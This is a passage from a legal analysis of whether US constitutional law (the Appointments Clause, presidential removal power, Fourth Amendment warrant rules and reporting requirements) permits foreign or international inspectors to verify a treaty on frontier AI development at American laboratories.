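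If the law gives the agency's vote automatic effect, companies C and D must admit inspectors as soon as the vote takes effect, with no chance to comment and no American decision to challenge. Their lawyers would cite the pesticide ruling and Carter Coal to argue that a foreign body had made federal law. The government would reply that Congress had knowingly accepted the arrangement in clear words. If the law was vague, the companies would probably win, because a court could read it to cover only the original threshold. If it was clear, the court would have to decide the question that the judges in the pesticide case avoided. The companies would have the better argument if the treaty did not limit how low the agency could set the threshold, because a judge would have no standard in the text for deciding whether the agency had exceeded its authority.

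If the law instead requires an American rule first, the agency's vote obliges the Commerce Department to consider the new threshold. The department publishes a proposal, receives objections from C and D, and issues a final rule that explains its reasons. The companies can challenge that rule in court as arbitrary or beyond the department's authority, but they can no longer plausibly argue that a foreign body made it.

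The main drawback is delay. Federal rulemaking often takes a year or more, and Mark and Scher doubt that ordinary procedure can keep pace with AI. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a foreign affairs function from public comment, but courts do not always accept the government's claim to the exemption. Congress would therefore do better to write a faster procedure into the law. It could give the department 60 days to accept or reject a threshold, and the treaty could allow each country the same period, so that the United States would not be in breach while it decided.

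Congress could also limit the department's discretion, for example by barring it from adopting a threshold below 10²⁴. Companies C and D could then be inspected if the department accepted the agency's vote. If the agency later voted for 10²³, the department could not adopt that threshold, and company E could refuse inspectors until Congress changed the law.

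## Who may carry out an inspection: the Appointments Clause and presidential control

The inspectors of an American AI laboratory may work for the Chinese government or an international agency, even if an American agency sets the computing threshold and an American official chooses the laboratory. They would read the company's logs and question its staff, much as federal investigators do, but the president would not have chosen them and could not dismiss them. Article II of the Constitution prescribes how people acquire federal power, and since the 1990s several lawyers have argued that it does not permit such inspectors.

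### What the Appointments Clause protects

Under the Appointments Clause, the president nominates "Officers of the United States" and appoints them with the Senate's consent. For "inferior Officers", Congress may instead let the president alone, a court or the head of a department make the appointment. Cabinet secretaries are principal officers, who need the Senate's consent, while the clerks of federal courts are inferior officers. Most people who work for the government are employees rather than officers, and the Clause does not govern how agencies hire them.

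The clause is meant to keep the branches separate, by stopping Congress from choosing the officials who carry out its laws, and to let voters know whom to blame for a bad appointment. Alexander Hamilton wrote in the Federalist Papers that the president would answer for a poor nomination and the Senate for rejecting a good candidate. John Yoo, in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), traces the second purpose to the colonists' resentment of the officials the king sent to govern them. He quotes a 1776 letter in which John Adams found "something very unnatural and odious in a Government 1000 Leagues off".

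In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), the Supreme Court wrote that the Appointments Clause protects the whole republic, so Congress and the president cannot agree to waive it. An inspection treaty would have the approval of the president and two-thirds of the Senate, but under *Freytag* that approval does not answer an objection based on the clause.

### How courts identify an officer

The modern test for who is an officer of the United States begins with *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created the Federal Election Commission to enforce the campaign finance laws and had let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members. The Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer and must be appointed as the Appointments Clause requires. The commissioners could write rules and sue violators, so congressional leaders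 could not appoint them. However, the Court let the commission keep collecting information, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees.

An officer must also hold a continuing position. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court held that a surgeon whom the Pension Office paid to examine applicants whenever it needed him was not an officer, because the work was occasional. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined the investment adviser Raymond Lucia $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. The commission's staff had selected the judge, although only the commissioners could have appointed an inferior officer. The Court held that the judge was an inferior officer because he held a permanent post, took testimony, ruled on evidence and could punish misconduct at hearings. It did not matter that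 the commissioners could review his decisions. Lucia won a new hearing before a different judge.

Courts then ask whether the officer is principal or inferior, which depends largely on supervision. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), patent judges appointed by the commerce secretary could cancel a patent, and nobody above them in the executive branch could reverse the decision. The Court held that inferior officers could not have such final power, and it fixed the problem by letting the director of the patent office, a principal officer, review their rulings. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court approved a panel of outside medical experts who decide which preventive services insurers must cover, because the health secretary can dismiss the members and block their recommendations.

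A federal factory inspector is usually an employee, because an officer directs the work and answers for it. A foreign inspector could do the same work without any American officer above them, so the constitutional objection is more about supervision than the inspector's daily tasks.

### Yoo's case against treaty inspectors

Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, made the argument about the Chemical Weapons Convention in testimony to a Senate subcommittee and then in his 1998 article. Congress had not yet passed the law implementing the convention, so he worked from the treaty and a pending House bill. Under them, staff of the treaty's Technical Secretariat in The Hague would inspect private American sites. Congress's technology office had estimated that more than 10,000 American sites could qualify for routine visits.

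Yoo argues that the inspectors would get their power from federal law, as a federal agent does when entering a factory against the owner's wishes. The bill made it illegal to refuse them entry or obstruct them. He also argues that their authority is significant, because they would choose the sites, in some cases at random, without having to show any suspicion to an American official. Once inside, they would decide what to examine, whom to interview and which samples to test, and the owner could face civil or criminal penalties for what they found.

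Finally, Yoo argued that the Secretariat was subject to none of the checks that apply to police officers. If officers abuse their search powers, a judge may refuse a warrant or exclude the evidence, their superiors may dismiss them, or voters may replace those superiors. The president could not remove the Secretariat's staff, and they took no orders from any American. Yoo concluded that the treaty gave federal power to people who were not federal officers, which Buckley forbids.

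He was wrong about one of the checks when he wrote that Congress could not use its control of spending to restrain the Secretariat. The Senate had attached a condition to its consent that threatened to withhold half of the annual US contribution if inspectors leaked confidential business information and the injured company could not obtain a remedy (Wingfield and Coyne 2002, *Constitutional & Policy Issues Regarding Domestic U.S. Enforcement*). The condition gives Congress influence over the agency as a whole, but not control over individual inspectors.

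Yoo supports his argument with *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Court struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. The Court did so mainly because the requirement commandeered state officials. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the president would lose control of law enforcement if Congress could hand federal duties to people outside the federal government. Yoo applies this reasoning to the Secretariat, arguing that if Congress cannot use local police chiefs to get around the president, it should not be able to use foreign inspectors to do so.

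Yoo also uses *Printz* to explain why state officials have been able to help enforce federal law since the early republic, although the president neither appoints nor dismisses them. He argues that they act voluntarily, with powers that their own states have given them, and remain accountable to American voters. He reasons similarly about other outsiders who help the government. An airline that searches luggage relies on its rights as a carrier, and foreign police who search a house abroad rely on their own country's law. The Secretariat's inspectors, by contrast, would have no right to enter an American factory unless federal law gave them one.

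### Yoo's remedies and Pilon's objection

Yoo thought Congress could repair the scheme, and he considered several ways to do it. Congress could change property law so that owners had no right to exclude the inspectors, but the government might then owe compensation for taking that right. It could let the Secretariat sue for access, but a lawsuit would take away the speed and secrecy of a short-notice visit. He preferred voluntary agreements with each site, which would give inspectors a contractual right to enter. Private evaluators already work this way when AI developers invite them to test models. However, a company with something to hide could refuse to sign.

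Yoo's last suggestion was to separate inspections from criminal law. Inspectors could still enter under federal law, and their findings could show that the United States had broken the treaty, but prosecutors could not use those findings against the owner. This would answer the objection that foreigners were investigating crimes, which Yoo regards as a core function of government. It would only partly answer his own argument, because inspectors could still enter private property against the owner's will. It would also weaken the deterrent effect of an AI agreement that relied on criminal penalties for banned research.

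In his testimony Yoo had offered another solution, in which a federal judicial officer would issue a warrant before each search. Roger Pilon, who directed constitutional studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, also testified against the treaty. He told the senators that Yoo had the appointments argument "exactly right". He added an argument from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people all powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. He said the people had never given Congress the power to pass its powers on to foreign officials.

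This addition does not strengthen the case much. Supporters of the treaty would say that the people gave the federal government the power to make treaties, and that admitting inspectors is one way to carry them out. The parties dispute whether the power extends that far, and the Tenth Amendment does not settle that dispute.

Pilon disagreed with Yoo mainly about the remedy. He warned that a warrant requirement would materially change the verification procedures, and that other countries could claim similar protections, making inspections there less useful to the United States. He concluded that any change that made the treaty constitutional would also defeat its purpose, and that the Senate should therefore reject it. The conflict is less severe than he suggested. A judge might take a few hours to confirm that the agreement covers a site, but this would not prevent the inspection, and a country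 that can wipe a server in that time could probably do so during the notice period anyway. However, an AI developer can delete or move files much faster than a chemical plant can dismantle equipment, so even a short delay would matter more for AI inspections than for chemical ones.

### The Justice Department's answers

The department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the executive branch but not the courts, defended the chemical treaty in 1996. According to Yoo, it told the Senate that the Appointments Clause covers only people who already work for the federal government, and so does not apply to international inspectors. The office had taken the same approach that May in general guidance signed by its head, Walter Dellinger, which defined an officer as someone who holds federal employment, exercises significant authority and serves in a continuing position. Under that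 test, giving authority to someone outside the government might violate other constitutional rules, but not the Appointments Clause.

Yoo replied that Congress could then evade the clause by giving power to people outside the government, such as by giving the election commission's powers to an advocacy group like Common Cause or letting the American Bar Association run courts-martial. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) gives his argument some support. Congress had set up the board, which inspects accounting firms and can punish them, as a private nonprofit corporation and declared that it was not part of the government. The parties nevertheless agreed that its members were officers, and the Court proceeded on that basis.

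The office later changed its view. Its April 2007 opinion, by Steven Bradbury, defined a federal office as a continuing position to which the law gives some of the government's sovereign power, including authority to bind other people for the public benefit. Hiring someone as a contractor, or describing them as something other than an employee, does not exempt them from the clause. The definition removes much of the support for the department's 1996 argument, although the opinion did not decide whether treaty inspectors hold federal offices.

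The government could still argue that the inspectors do not hold continuing positions. Besides *Germaine*, it would cite *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), in which customs officials picked a merchant to help value a disputed shipment. The Court held that he was not an officer because his job ended once that shipment was valued. Yoo dismisses both cases as concerning people who only advised. That understates the merchant's role in *Auffmordt*, since the valuation he took part in was final by statute.

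This reasoning would favour the most confrontational visits under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI agreement. A team that assembles for one challenge inspection and then disperses resembles the merchant. Inspectors who monitor a data centre throughout the year, or auditors who sit inside a research team, hold something much closer to a permanent post. Even a challenge team is an imperfect match, because its members may be permanent staff of an international agency. A temporary role may also not be enough to avoid officer status, since the Court treated a temporary prosecutor as an officer in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988).

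### Whether the inspectors exercise American power

Another defence of treaty inspectors is that they act under international law. The Buckley test covers authority exercised under "the laws of the United States", whereas the inspectors' employer, mission and instructions all come from an international agreement. The argument works well for a government laboratory, where the United States itself consents to the visit. At a private laboratory, a treaty that lacks domestic force gives the inspectors no right against the owner. If Congress passes a statute requiring the company to admit them, the inspectors depend on American law as soon as the company refuses.

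A statute could preserve part of this defence by giving all the powers to American officials and only permitting foreign inspectors to accompany them. The company's legal duty would then be to obey the American officials. The foreign inspectors could ask to see a training log, but only an American official could require the company to produce it.

Supporters also say that inspectors only find facts, while governments decide what follows. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court allowed an improperly appointed commission to continue its investigative work. Under *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, agencies may obtain facts and advice from outsiders. An international expert who analyses power readings for the Commerce Department would probably fit within these cases. *Buckley* is weaker support for an inspector who can enter and search a building,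 because the Court treated investigation as an aid to making laws, whereas an inspector checks whether a company has obeyed them. In *Lucia*, the Court also found that a judge was an officer partly because of his power over evidence, even though others could make the final decision.

### The president's control after Trump v. Slaughter

A separate objection rests on the opening words of Article II, which vest "the executive Power" in the president, and on the president's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that because presidents cannot execute every law in person, they must be able to remove the subordinates who act for them. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it let Congress protect members of the FTC from dismissal without cause, reasoning that their work was partly legislative and partly judicial,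 not executive.

The Supreme Court ended that exception in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed two Democratic FTC commissioners in March 2025, saying that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the lower courts ruled for her because *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. On 29 June 2026 the justices reversed by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. His examples from the FTC's work included issuing binding rules, investigating whether businesses comply, and suing on behalf of the United States. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution contains no provision on removal and that Congress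 had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

Although *Slaughter* concerned American officials and does not mention treaties, it strengthens the objection to foreign inspectors in two ways. First, checking a company's compliance with federal law now looks more plainly executive, which weakens the defence that inspectors only find facts. Second, if Congress may not protect a Senate-confirmed American official from the president, it is harder to see why it could give similar work to foreigners who were never under the president's control. In 1998 Yoo had to address *Morrison*, which had upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss an independent prosecutor. He argued that even *Morrison* assumed the president must keep some power of removal. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, reads *Slaughter* as embracing the unitary executive theory, under which all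 executive power belongs to the president. Yoo's conclusion follows much more easily from that theory.

The opinion also leaves the government some arguments. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited the passage in *Buckley* about investigation. He declined to define the outer limits of executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the status of inferior officers also remains unsettled. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court relied on the history of the early national banks to uphold protection from dismissal for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Defenders of an AI treaty could also cite history, such as the joint commissions under the Jay Treaty, but none of these commissions entered private factories.

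The government might also argue that in *Slaughter* Congress had imposed the restriction on the president, whereas a president negotiates and signs a treaty willingly. This argument is weak under *Free Enterprise Fund*, where the Court said that a president's approval does not cure a breach of the separation of powers, since one president cannot give away the authority of the next.

### What the courts have decided

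No reported American decision appears to settle whether foreign or international inspectors must be appointed under Article II. The closest disputes concern the North American trade panels, which began with the agreement between the United States and Canada that took effect in 1989. Each panel has five members, some of them foreign, and replaces an American court in deciding whether a US agency applied American trade law correctly. The president does not nominate the panellists for Senate confirmation.

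Critics have challenged the panels under the Appointments Clause more than once without getting a ruling on the question. In 1997 the appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by the American Coalition for Competitive Trade for lack of standing. In 2006 the same court dismissed a challenge by American lumber producers. The United States and Canada had by then settled their dispute over Canadian lumber, and the court concluded that it had no jurisdiction.

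The panels are a mixed precedent for AI inspections. They have more legal power than an inspector, because they interpret American law and bind an American agency. But they sit for a single case, which helps the government argue that their members hold no continuing office, and they never enter anyone's premises. Their survival for more than 35 years proves little about their validity, since no court has reached the merits.

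Because of this objection, Congress provided that if a court struck down the panels' direct authority, the president could accept their decisions and order American agencies to carry them out. President Ronald Reagan signed an order at the end of 1988 that accepted all such decisions in advance. Under this fallback, an American official would formally accept the panels' decisions, but before reading any of them.

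In *Leu v. International Boundary Commission* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the president could remove the American member of a treaty body. The commission, which has one American and one Canadian member, had told a couple in Washington State to remove a garden wall that stood too close to the border. President George W. Bush dismissed the American commissioner during the resulting dispute, and the commissioner claimed that the treaty made him independent. The ruling would help a president control American members of an AI inspectorate, but it gives him no power over its Chinese members.

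### Whether an American escort cures the defect

The simplest solution would be to appoint the inspectors as officers of the United States. But they would then swear an oath to support the Constitution and serve under the president, so China would have no reason to trust them. Most proposals therefore keep the foreign inspectors and add a host-state escort, an official of the inspected country who accompanies them.

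Two articles from the Federalist Society, an organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers, disagree about whether this is enough. Wingfield and Coyne think it probably is. They explain that, for the chemical treaty, the Senate ensured that an inferior officer would always be present, from the Defense Department at military sites and the Commerce Department elsewhere. They take the system's fairly smooth operation as evidence that it meets the objection. That record shows that companies have tolerated the arrangement, perhaps for commercial reasons, but no judge has ruled on it.

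The other article, the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), was written under a pseudonym by a government arms-control lawyer. The article calls the escorts' function "primarily ministerial", meaning that they would act as hosts while the international inspectors made the choices. It argues that inspectors become officers of the United States when they decide what to search and then search it. It suggests that a mandatory warrant might solve the problem if the magistrate could actually refuse it. It also cites *United States v. Mazurie* as a bar on delegating coercive power, although the Court upheld the delegation to a tribe in that case.

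The pseudonymous lawyer has the better argument about presence. Buckley asks who exercises authority, and an official who merely watches exercises none. *Arthrex* and *Braidwood* suggest that an escort could cure the defect if he or his superiors controlled the important decisions. The possibilities differ a good deal:

| Power of the American official | Who decides on the search | Likely strength against an appointments challenge |
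|---|---|---|
| Accompanies the inspectors and takes notes | The foreign inspectors | Weak |
| Stops them if they exceed the agreed terms | The foreign inspectors, within limits | Uncertain |
| Can refuse or narrow the visit beforehand, and directs it on site | The American official | Good |
| Conducts the search while the foreigners watch and put questions | The American official | Strongest |

The Commerce Department must have a real power to refuse inspection requests. The appeals court in *U.S. Telecom* warned that agencies may not rubber-stamp decisions made by outsiders, and a department that approved every request within minutes would invite that criticism. The approving official should record why the agreement covers the site and what the inspectors may see. The official can properly agree with a foreign body's reasons after considering them.

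The American official must also hold a valid appointment. Some judges might consider an escort an officer if he has the power to open a private laboratory and direct a search. In *Lucia*, Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would have treated any federal official with a continuing statutory duty, however minor, as an officer. The safe course is for the commerce secretary to formally appoint the senior escorts as inferior officers and for a Senate-confirmed official to supervise them. This would add almost no burden and would remove an easy ground for a lawsuit.

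Escorting inspectors is harder at an AI company than at a chemical plant. An escort in a factory can see which valve an inspector approaches, but an escort beside a computer may not understand why the inspector wants a particular file. If the inspectors could direct AI systems, as in the "whole-lab inspection" described in AI Frontiers, one instruction might open thousands of documents before the escort had read the first. To control such a search, the American side would need staff who understand the company's systems. They could approve each instruction in advance and review the results before the foreign inspectors saw them. If inspectors stayed at a data centre all year, American officials would have to stay too.

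The more control the American official has, the less the other country can rely on the inspection. Before *Slaughter*, Congress might have given the decision to an independent commission whose members a president could not dismiss for admitting inspectors. Now the president could probably remove them, and China would know that. An agreement can allow for this by requiring a country that refuses an inspection to give reasons and offer other evidence within a day or two, and by letting the other country suspend its own limits if that evidence does not satisfy it. The company could still challenge an American decision in court, and the foreign state would have a remedy that required no power over the company.

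## Entry without the owner's consent: warrants, property and trade secrets

Even if a properly appointed American official approves an inspection and leads foreign inspectors to a developer's laboratory, the company can refuse to let them in. Whether the official may enter anyway depends mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. This protection extends to companies. The Supreme Court recognised company records as protected papers in 1906, as the Small Business Association of Michigan (2026) noted in a brief to the Court. If the inspectors do get in, the Fifth Amendment governs whether the United States owes the company money for the intrusion or for any secrets it loses.

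### Warrants for business inspections

The modern rules date from 1967, when the Supreme Court decided *Camara v. Municipal Court*. San Francisco had prosecuted Roland Camara for refusing to let housing inspectors into his apartment without a warrant. The Court ruled for him, but it also made warrants for such inspections much easier to get than police search warrants. To search a home, police must normally show probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is there. To get an administrative warrant, a housing inspector need only show that the city has reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as the time since the last inspection, and that the building meets them. On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the warrant requirement to businesses, ruling for a man who had kept a fire inspector out of his locked warehouse.

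In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court applied the warrant rule to a federal statute that let workplace safety inspectors enter almost any business without a warrant. The owner of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho, had turned an inspector away after learning that nobody had complained about his company. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the inspector needed a warrant. He could have obtained one by showing that the agency had picked the firm under a general enforcement plan based on neutral criteria. The government worried that inspectors would lose the element of surprise, but the Court noted that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the owner.

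An AI treaty could meet the standard for an administrative warrant in routine inspections. If inspectors visited every company that had trained a model above a computing threshold, or chose companies from that group by lot, an American official could show a judge in a few pages that the selection was neutral. A warrant for a challenge inspection would be harder to get, because a rival government picks the company on suspicion, which is not a neutral criterion. The official would then need specific evidence of a breach, though less than a criminal warrant requires. The rival government's only evidence may be secret intelligence that it does not want to reveal. The treaty could require it to give the host country enough evidence to justify a warrant, for a judge to read under seal, and deny it the inspection if it refused.

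An inspection aimed mainly at collecting evidence for a prosecution generally needs a criminal warrant. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court let firefighters look for the cause of a fire under the easier rules but required a criminal warrant once investigators began gathering evidence of arson. If Congress makes banned AI research a crime, inspectors who find signs of it may have to stop and let the Justice Department apply for a second warrant.

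### Businesses that officials may inspect without a warrant

The Court has made an exception for what it calls closely regulated industries. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a federal agent asked a New Mexico pawnbroker licensed to sell guns to open his locked storeroom, and found two sawed-off rifles he was not licensed to possess. The Court upheld the search. It reasoned that gun laws work only if inspectors can come often and unannounced, and that a dealer who takes a federal licence knows that inspections come with it.

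*New York v. Burger* (1987) set the current conditions. Police officers had entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law on dismantling vehicles, copied serial numbers and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search by six votes to three. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Invalidates Los Angeles Law Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* (2015) summarises the three conditions that such a law must satisfy:

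1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulation.
2. Inspectors need to enter without a warrant for the regulation to work.
3. The law gives owners an adequate substitute for a warrant, chiefly by telling them that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

In *New York v. Burger*, Burger's lawyers pointed out that New York's law was fairly new. The Supreme Court answered that cars were also fairly new and that junkyards like Burger's were a branch of a much older regulated trade. Justice William Brennan warned in dissent that if dismantling cars was closely regulated, few businesses would fall outside that category.

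The Court limited warrantless inspections in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests and show them to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused risked jail. Five justices struck down the requirement to show the records because hoteliers could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before complying. The city could easily have allowed that review. According to the Supreme Court's summary of the ruling, officers can issue administrative subpoenas, which require no probable cause, and the hotel can then contest the demand. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* says that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering may seize the register until the dispute is over. An AI inspection could work the same way, with American officials sealing the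 training logs while a judge hears the company's objections.

Los Angeles also argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry. The majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. Hotels needed licences, paid special taxes and had to meet sanitary rules, but so did many other businesses, and the majority thought that treating hotels as closely regulated would leave little of the general rule. Three dissenters, led by Justice Antonin Scalia, would have counted hotels as closely regulated.

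### Whether frontier AI could qualify

Frontier AI has been regulated much less than hotels had been. Congress has not required a licence to train a model, and the scheme that Mark and Scher modelled on the regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants remains a proposal. The White House's AI accord is voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and New York has enacted a similar law. But publishing documents is much less intrusive than the constant supervision gun dealers face, and the California law gives officials no right to enter a laboratory.

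The government would have three answers. The first is that a recent law was enough in *Burger*, though AI training is not an obvious branch of any older regulated trade. The second is that frontier AI is dangerous. Rory Little, a law professor who analysed *Patel* for SCOTUSblog, read the ruling as confining the exception to intrinsically dangerous industries. Hotels failed that test, but a frontier developer might pass it, especially if it has warned in its own publications that its models could help people build weapons. The third is that lower courts have kept extending the list of closely regulated industries. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business and found that *Patel* had not displaced its older decisions. However, the Third Circuit refused to treat producers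 of sexually explicit films as closely regulated in *Free Speech Coalition v. Attorney General* (2016).

These answers are unlikely to succeed without a new federal law. If Congress licensed frontier training, the exception would become plausible, but the second and third conditions would still be hard to meet. A judge can approve a warrant within hours and without telling the company, so the government would have to show that even a few hours' delay gives the company time to destroy evidence. The law would also have to limit what inspectors may look at. The New York statute limited them to vehicles, parts and the related records, during business hours. The AI Frontiers essay proposes giving an inspector read-only access to all of a company's messages, with no comparable limit.

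State constitutions can limit inspections more strictly. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in 1992, according to a note published with the text of *Burger*. But a state constitution restrains state inspectors and would not stop a federal inspection under a treaty.

Drafters should therefore assume that inspectors need a warrant whenever a company refuses entry. Requiring one adds little burden, and Congress already provides for warrants in the chemical weapons statute.

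### When a foreign inspector's search counts as American

The Fourth Amendment restrains the US government. It does not apply to a burglar, or to a Chinese official who enters a San Francisco laboratory without US authorization. The official would be trespassing, and the company could call the police.

Courts have dealt mostly with foreign police who search abroad, under their own country's law, and hand the results to American prosecutors. The evidence is usually admissible even if the police had no warrant. Courts apply a different rule when American agents take a substantial part in the search, which makes it a joint venture. The principle comes from *Lustig v. United States* (1949), a case about local police, in which Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a search is federal if a federal official had a hand in it.

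*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, collects the tests that appeals courts use to decide when a private searcher has become an agent of the government. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the searcher meant to help the government or serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits find government action if the searcher performed a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the two cooperated closely.

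The Ninth Circuit's second question, about the searcher's motive, fits a treaty inspection badly. A Chinese inspector comes to protect China's interests, so a court that looked only at motive might call the search private, even though the company would have no choice about it. The Sixth Circuit's tests fit better, because a statute that punishes the company for refusing entry compels the search.

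Under *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), an inspection by foreign inspectors would probably count as a government search. Federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and allowed them to run further tests. The government argued that the optional tests were private searches. The Court disagreed, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests, and reserved a right to the results. A law that opens a laboratory to foreign inspectors would do at least as much. It would remove the owner's right to refuse, and the United States would want the visit because its own inspections abroad depend on allowing such visits.

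A company could therefore invoke the Fourth Amendment against almost any inspection that American law forces on it, whoever carries it out. Under *Reid v. Covert*, a treaty could not remove that right.

Fourth Amendment protection also depends on who the owner is. In its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, filed with the Supreme Court in August 2026, the Department of Justice stressed that the Amendment protects "the people", which excludes foreigners outside the United States with no substantial connection to it. An American developer is clearly protected, but a foreign firm that rents American chips from an office overseas might not be.

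### What the arms-control lawyers concluded

Lawyers first worked through these questions for nuclear weapons. Louis Henkin's *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958), published while governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, concluded that the Constitution allowed most of the inspection an arms treaty was likely to need, although the Bill of Rights would affect how inspectors entered private property and questioned people. Henkin wrote nine years before *Camara*, so he could not account for its warrant requirement or how easily inspectors could meet it. Yoo credits him with identifying many of the later problems, and quotes his observation that the Supreme Court had never held a treaty provision unconstitutional.

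Two articles reopened the subject in 1988, after the United States had proposed a chemical weapons ban with very intrusive inspections in 1984 and agreed in December 1987 to let Soviet inspectors visit missile sites. Edward Tanzman, writing in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, thought a treaty could permit inspections without warrants if it limited them carefully enough to substitute for a judge's approval, as *Burger* had recently allowed for junkyards. David Koplow, in the *New York University Law Review*, doubted that this reasoning applied far beyond arms makers. A missile contractor is already under government supervision and can accept inspection as a term of its contract. The owner of an ordinary business or private house has not agreed to inspection, and Koplow saw serious constitutional difficulty in searching such a place on demand because another country suspected it.

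*Patel* has since strengthened Koplow's position by keeping the exception narrow and requiring review before compliance. An AI developer is also closer to the ordinary business he describes than to a missile contractor. Some frontier developers sell to the Pentagon, but a defence contract for one service does not make a company's whole research programme comparable to a regulated arms factory.

The Chemical Weapons Convention includes a clause meant to avoid this conflict. According to Yoo, it lets a country take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and proprietary rights when it grants access for a challenge inspection, but not use them to hide a breach. Yoo thought the clause apparently let the United States ask for changes to an inspection because of a warrant requirement or a claim for compensation, but he found it unclear how this would work. A similar clause in an AI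 treaty should specify what happens if a judge refuses the warrant. Otherwise the two governments would first argue about the refusal during a crisis.

### Reports and remote monitoring

A treaty could reduce the number of visits by making companies report their computing use. Compulsory reports also raise a Fourth Amendment question, which courts have recently disagreed about in cases on the Corporate Transparency Act. Congress passed the Act in 2021 to expose the owners of shell companies. It requires a business to tell the Treasury the name, birth date, address and identity number of anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or has substantial control over it.

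In March 2025 Judge Robert Jonker, of the federal district court in western Michigan, held that the Corporate Transparency Act's reporting requirements were an unreasonable search. According to Allen Matkins' *Will Ling Chi Kill The Corporate Transparency Act?*, his judgment protected only the plaintiffs and their members. An extract in *W.D.Mich.: Corporate Transparency Act reporting requirements are an unreasonable search* (2025) shows that he considered the information commercially sensitive and historically private, and objected to making companies judge who had "substantial control".

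The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the Corporate Transparency Act in December 2025 (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). It relied on *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), where the Supreme Court allowed a rule requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The bank reports were limited in content and related to a real concern about crime, and the appeals court thought the Act's ownership reports were no more detailed.

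The Small Business Association of Michigan, which had won before Judge Jonker, urged the Supreme Court to review this decision. It argued that *Shultz* concerned banks, a heavily regulated industry, and transactions that were suspicious because of their size, whereas the Act covered millions of ordinary firms. The association also said nobody disputed that a compelled report is a search, but the Department of Justice assumed this only for the sake of argument. The Department's main answer was that the Treasury had exempted all domestic companies in August 2026, which left about 28,000 foreign companies to report in the first year.

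On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place but does not endorse it. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon to overturn the exemption, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). The states also want to stop the Treasury from deleting reports it has already received, which it plans to do by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). If the states win, domestic companies would have to report again and could bring new Fourth Amendment claims. Some of those claims would probably arise in the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in California.

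A duty to report large training runs resembles the bank rule more than the Transparency Act. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover only a small class of events, as the $10,000 threshold did for cash, and a company can state the number of chips, the dates and the location without revealing how its model works. The Small Business Association complained that the Act lets the Treasury pass reports to foreign agencies without a court's approval, and the Justice Department replied that disclosures must follow the applicable treaties. Foreign access would be a more serious issue under an AI treaty, which would exist partly to share the reports, so Congress would have to write the limits on foreign use into the statute.

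Lu makes much the same distinction for cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal carried out an order by President Joe Biden that President Trump revoked a year later. In Lu's view the government may demand objective figures such as processing power and training time, but it faces legal problems when it asks for the content of a customer's work or for a judgment about how dangerous a model is. She argues that customers who encrypt their data have a reasonable expectation that it will stay private, though she acknowledges that courts have not settled this and that the legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees.

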